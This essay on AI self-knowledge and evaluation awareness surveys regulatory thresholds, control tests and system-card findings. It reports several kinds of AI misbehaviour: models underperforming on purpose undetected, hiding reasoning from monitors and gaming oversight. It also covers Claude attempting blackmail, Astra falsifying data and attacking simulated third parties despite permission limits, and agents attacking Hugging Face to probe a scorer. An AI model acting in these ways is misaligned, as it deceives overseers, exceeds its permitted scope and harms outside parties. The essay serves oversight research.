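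Models therefore use some of the same concepts for themselves and for others. This is not enough to support the second premise of the threshold argument, because nearly every theory of self-knowledge allows for shared concepts. The theories disagree about how a mind finds out that a concept applies to itself, and a shared direction for fear does not help to decide between them. Removing J-space directions is also imprecise, since it impairs many kinds of writing and reasoning unrelated to minds.

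Some findings suggest a degree of separation between how models represent themselves and how they represent others. After post-training, the J-space favours the assistant's perspective over the user's. Gemma's ability to detect injected thoughts also depended on the role it was playing. When Macar and colleagues turned the prompt into a story about an AI called Bob, the model began to report injected thoughts when there were none.

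The existing tools would allow a direct test. Researchers could reset the gates in Gemma and see whether its answers about Sally and Noor get worse, or disable the heads that track Noor's belief and see whether the model gets worse at predicting its own choices. Gurnee and colleagues used fourteen tasks to test what a model loses without its J-space, but none was a false-belief task.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues trained language models to produce more similar activations for prompts about the model itself and matching prompts about someone else. Afterwards the models were much less likely to mislead a would-be burglar about which room held the valuables. The idea is that deceiving someone requires keeping what they believe separate from what you know.

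Because the training imposed the overlap, the result doesn't show how much of it language models have naturally. It does suggest that the distance between the two kinds of representation affects behaviour. But honest uses of theory of mind need that distance too. Zhu and colleagues improved their models' answers by pushing the character's view and the reader's view further apart, and a model that could no longer separate them would wrongly predict that Sally will look in the box.

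## What developers, evaluators and regulators look for and have seen

A company about to release a model is concerned with whether it has enough information about its situation to make safety tests misleading or to escape control. Regulators share this concern, and official documents now list such abilities among the sources of risk. Developers publish some measurements of these abilities in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

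### Self-knowledge in the official criteria

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that supply the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes one way to meet some of these obligations. An appendix lists 14 capabilities that companies should treat as possible sources of large-scale risk. One is "self-reasoning", such as a model's ability to reason about itself, its implementation or its environment, and to detect whether it is being evaluated. Others include deceiving people, planning far ahead and evading oversight.

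The entry on self-reasoning combines abilities that can exist separately. A model might recognise a test because an email in it is clumsily written, without any access to its own activations. Gemma's circuit for detecting injected concepts would not necessarily help it recognise a test. If a company reported a single score for self-reasoning, a regulator would not know which of these abilities the model had.

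Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts led the drafting of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under the code, each company must list the risks that its model might pose, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which are systemic. It must also consider four specified risks, including loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The code lists self-reasoning as one possible source of this risk, alongside misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking. A company therefore has to assess loss of control even if its model shows no self-reasoning, and finding self-reasoning does not by itself trigger any particular measure. Companies define their own tiers of risk and could build one around self-reasoning, but the code doesn't require it. The EU AI Act bases its numerical threshold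 on computing power, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to setting a threshold for self-knowledge. It distinguishes critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, from tracked levels, at which the harm could be significant but not severe. One tracked level, Stealth and Situational Awareness, covers the ability to get round basic oversight (stealth) and the ability to discover and use relevant details of the deployment setting (situational awareness). A model reaches this level when it has enough of both that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

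Development can continue after a model reaches this level. Google DeepMind would assess the remaining risk periodically, including the risk from using the model inside the company, and would add safeguards if it was too high. It could also accept the risk if it judged the model very unlikely to have the dispositions that would make it dangerous. The critical levels for misalignment concern how far a model can speed up or automate AI research, so a model could not reach them through self-knowledge alone.

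In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described an initial approach to the danger that an AI system might deliberately undermine human control. It proposed to watch for a baseline ability in instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about how to achieve a goal. The September 2025 version of the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* still described the approach as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The tracked level of April 2026 has such criteria.

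A level like this works like a speed limit. It sets a point at which to act, but risk does not suddenly jump there. Google DeepMind's level therefore does not support the claim that self-modelling brings a step change in risk. It requires stealth as well as awareness, and the awareness concerns the model's deployment, not its own reasoning or internal states.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably, and treats it as one of several abilities that bear on loss of control. OpenAI's thresholds cover biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, as well as AI self-improvement. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI judged in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the "High" level for self-improvement, the first of the company's publicly released models to do so. This kind of self-improvement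 does not require a self-model, because a model can improve the code that trains its successors, as a human engineer would, without knowing anything about its own mind. None of these documents sets a separate threshold for self-modelling.

### What a failed test can rule out

Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, built tests for the two abilities that Google DeepMind tracks. Five of the tests measure whether a model can reason about oversight and circumvent it, and eleven measure whether it can use reasoning about itself, its environment and its deployment to achieve something. The researchers were concerned with scheming, which they define as knowingly and covertly pursuing an objective that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

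They use the tests to argue that a model is harmless because it is incapable. If a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, then one that fails the tests almost certainly can't cause such harm, whatever its goals. Passing the tests doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because it may have both abilities and use neither against anyone. None of the models that Phuong and colleagues tested showed concerning levels of either ability. But the work first appeared in 2025, and the models it covers are older and weaker than those now in use.

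The argument also assumes that a model which fails the tests has tried to pass. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released that September, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the company's monitors detecting it. The researchers had told it to underperform, so the result doesn't show that it would do so unprompted. But if a model can hide an ability when told to, a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability. Evaluators would need another reason to believe that it tried, such as evidence from its activations or from a version of the model trained to do its best.

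### Recognising an evaluation

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that someone is testing it. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They gave models transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked how likely each transcript was to come from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple human baseline scored 0.92. Because the question mentioned tests, the result doesn't show how often models think of the possibility unprompted.

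Training can make models more likely to consider that they are being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that this evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. One run cannot show which part of the training caused the increase, but the increase shows that a model's size alone doesn't determine the ability.

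For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used a method that falls between a test and an observation. It took 54,218 coding tasks from past internal use and kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn. GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, then each wrote a new last turn, while another language model simulated the software tools' responses. OpenAI searched the models' written reasoning for signs of evaluation awareness. Apollo did the same in its own tests of deception and sabotage. Because Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning, it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

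| Setting | Model | Runs in which the reasoning showed evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| Simulated coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |

The newer model showed more awareness in both settings, but the setting mattered at least as much as the model. Astra mentioned a possible test about four times as often in Apollo's scenarios as in the simulated coding tasks. Apollo's scenarios may look more like tests, since people rarely give an assistant an opportunity to deceive them. A figure for evaluation awareness therefore depends on both the model and the test, so comparing figures from different companies' system cards would be misleading.

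The rate was 0.76% in the original, real coding conversations. Several different models produced those conversations, so OpenAI prefers another measure of the simulation's realism. It showed GPT-5.6 Sol a real and a simulated version of the same task and asked which was real. Sol chose the simulated version 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. This is a fairly good result for the simulation, but Sol is the weaker model, and it was comparing two finished transcripts, whereas Astra had to judge from its own situation alone and could probe the simulated tools.

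A model's suspicion that it is being tested is more likely to be right when tests are common. Suppose, for illustration, that a model suspects a test in 9.6% of tests and in 0.76% of real tasks. Its suspicions would be right 93% of the time if half of its tasks were tests, but only about 1% of the time if one task in a thousand were a test. To behave differently under observation, a model would therefore need information about how often people test it, as well as what a test looks like. Developers can exploit this by making some tests look like ordinary work and by checking some ordinary work as carefully as a test.

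### Awareness that the written reasoning leaves out

All the figures in the table count what models wrote. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about grading, and that the model did not always put either into words. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5, released the same month, expressed evaluation awareness in words significantly more often than earlier models did. Counts of written mentions can't measure total awareness, because a model that mentions tests more often may recognise more of them or may only mention more of the ones it recognises.

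Changes in how models reason make their written reasoning harder to rely on. OpenAI found that Astra wrote shorter reasoning than Sol and could do much more without writing any. It also had more control over what it wrote. In one set of tests, the researchers gave models a problem and an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not cause this by rewarding particular kinds of reasoning during training, and is still investigating the cause.

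This is a form of control over one's own thinking, so it bears on the fourth premise of the threshold argument. But the written reasoning is an output, and a model may write it in lowercase without changing the computation behind it. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra could hide one line of reasoning inside a text that seemed to be about something else. The more immediate problem is measurement. If a future system card reports less awareness of being tested in the written reasoning, the model may have noticed fewer tests or only written less about them.

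Evaluators could check for evaluation awareness by examining activations. Gurnee and colleagues found test-related words there before Claude had written anything. The European code asks companies to give evaluation teams access to activations as appropriate, and OpenAI is considering activation monitoring as an alternative to reading a model's reasoning. The need for an alternative is growing. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi infers from this that future models in the series will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are not enough to establish that, though the increase is consistent with the other figures.

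### How awareness changes what a test shows

Evaluation awareness matters for safety if it affects behaviour. The usual fear is that a model behaves well because it has noticed the test. In OpenAI's coding simulation, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, such as deleting data without asking, which was 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra had about 57% fewer. The improvement therefore doesn't come from cases where Astra said it suspected a test, though it could still come from cases where Astra suspected one and didn't say so.

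OpenAI also tracks a broader behaviour it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how people will grade, reward or monitor it. This isn't necessarily dishonest, since a student who thinks about the marking scheme does the same. OpenAI reserves the term "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. For example, a model might leave a vulnerable server alone because it has worked out that the evaluators planted it as bait. The model would then score well for restraint that it might not show elsewhere.

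OpenAI has another language model read the reasoning and judge whether the awareness led to the behaviour in order to find such cases. OpenAI concedes that this judgement doesn't establish causation. A model might mention the bait in its reasoning but would have left the server alone even without noticing it. Researchers have to intervene to establish a cause, for example by removing the model's test-related representations. Doing this led Claude to attempt blackmail in a small share of runs.

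In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo judged that, given Astra's high evaluation awareness and the short time available, such low rates are not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Apollo's testing lasted three days. The European code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, though Apollo did only part of the testing on Astra.

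Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated third parties outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked them in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that no real system was at risk, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world.

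The institute does not regard this as a safe excuse. In earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside their limits. A model that believes nothing is real could therefore cause harm even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. A more accurate picture of its own circumstances would make such a model safer, but it would make a model that wanted to hide its misconduct more dangerous. A regulator therefore can't tell from a measure of situational awareness alone whether a model has become more or less of a risk.

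### The scorer in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident was not a planned test of how the agents would treat an outside company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

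An agent can have a motive like this without modelling another mind. The scorer in such an evaluation is usually a program that checks a result against fixed rules, so the agent needs only to predict what score its submission will receive. This prediction has the same form as the robot arm's prediction of where its hand would go. Similarly, a driver who works out what triggers a speed camera is modelling a mechanism, though she would be modelling a mind if she wondered whether a police officer had seen her and would believe her excuse.

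A false-belief task would not settle whether an agent is modelling people or only the scoring program, because a program can be out of date too. If the scorer reads an old file, the agent can predict that the score will be wrong without attributing a belief to anything, just as a child can say what the outdated Polaroid shows in Zaitchik's task. Better evidence would be signs that the agent is reasoning about the people behind the scorer. It might consider what they meant the exercise to measure, whether they would accept an answer obtained in an unexpected way, and what they would do if they found out.

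A test that OpenAI built afterwards shows traces of this. It gives a model a very hard task next to a tempting target outside the permitted scope. Much of Astra's reasoning about its evaluation concerned whether the task was impossible on purpose, which attributes an intention to a designer. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how someone had constructed the trap. In the UK institute's simulations, Astra sometimes asked for permission, recognised the replies as automated, and went ahead anyway, so it can apparently tell a person from a machine. All of this evidence comes from later tests, and the wording of a model's reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour.

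Sol also speculated in its reasoning that other agents might be present and that it could contact them. It did so in 43% of a sample of runs from the same test, compared with under 4% for Astra. This requires only a very simple model of another agent, with no view about what that agent believes. An agent in a system that has often run many copies at once might treat the presence of others as a fact about its surroundings.

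The incident is thus better evidence that the agents reasoned about their own evaluation than that they understood anyone's mind. It only partly supports the third premise of the threshold argument, which concerns a system that foresees how its overseers will react. OpenAI reacted with stricter controls on training and evaluation. The agents may not have foreseen this, or they may have foreseen it and acted no differently. Their interest in the scorer doesn't show which is true.

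Researchers could investigate further by giving agents in a sealed environment the complete scoring rules in advance. If the agents had gone out of bounds to understand the scorer, they should then go out of bounds less often. If they mainly wanted a high score, knowing the rules might make little difference. The researchers could also replace the scoring program with a human judge known to hold a mistaken opinion. An agent that looked into the judge's opinion and adapted its answer to it would be modelling a mind.

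### From an incident to a measurement

An incident of this kind is in one way better evidence than any planned test, because no evaluator designed the situation to bring out the behaviour. It proves that the behaviour can happen, at least in those circumstances. But the agents were still being evaluated, so the incident is weaker evidence of how they would act when doing ordinary work for a customer. It also doesn't show how common the behaviour is, because investigators learn of incidents when something goes wrong and tend not to notice the runs in which agents stayed within their limits. If agents influence one another, many of them behaving badly may count as little more than one observation.

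The causes are even harder to establish. During an incident, the task, the tools, the agents' training and the messages they exchange all vary together, and there is no comparison group in which only one of them differs. Investigators can read the agents' reasoning, but it is the same kind of evidence as models' explanations of their written answers, which have been shown to be unreliable.

OpenAI turned the incident into a test that it could repeat on different models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of runs, while Astra did so in none. In a separate test, OpenAI gave agents access to a simulated message board that contained improper instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs. Astra never did, although it read or used the board in 27%.

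But developers have strong reasons to make sure their models pass a test based on a famous failure. OpenAI later added a note to the system card explaining how the test relates to Astra's training and warning that not observing failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. The UK institute's results support this warning, since Astra went out of bounds in a scenario that OpenAI hadn't written. OpenAI's coding simulation is useful here because its tasks come from everyday work. It produced few serious flags for either model, and none at the highest level of severity, which the company reserves for conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI attributes most of the misconduct it sees in coding to eagerness to finish the task and a generous reading of what users allow, neither of which requires a model of the overseer.

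Incidents can change an official risk rating even when their cause is unclear. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the company had rated the alignment risk of its Fable 5 model as very low. In its system card for Fable 5.1 that September, Anthropic cited increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published later that month, describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, reports that the rating was still low for Mythos 5.2 in November. Anthropic attributed the small change from "very low" to "low" to how models had behaved, not to any measurement of their self-knowledge.
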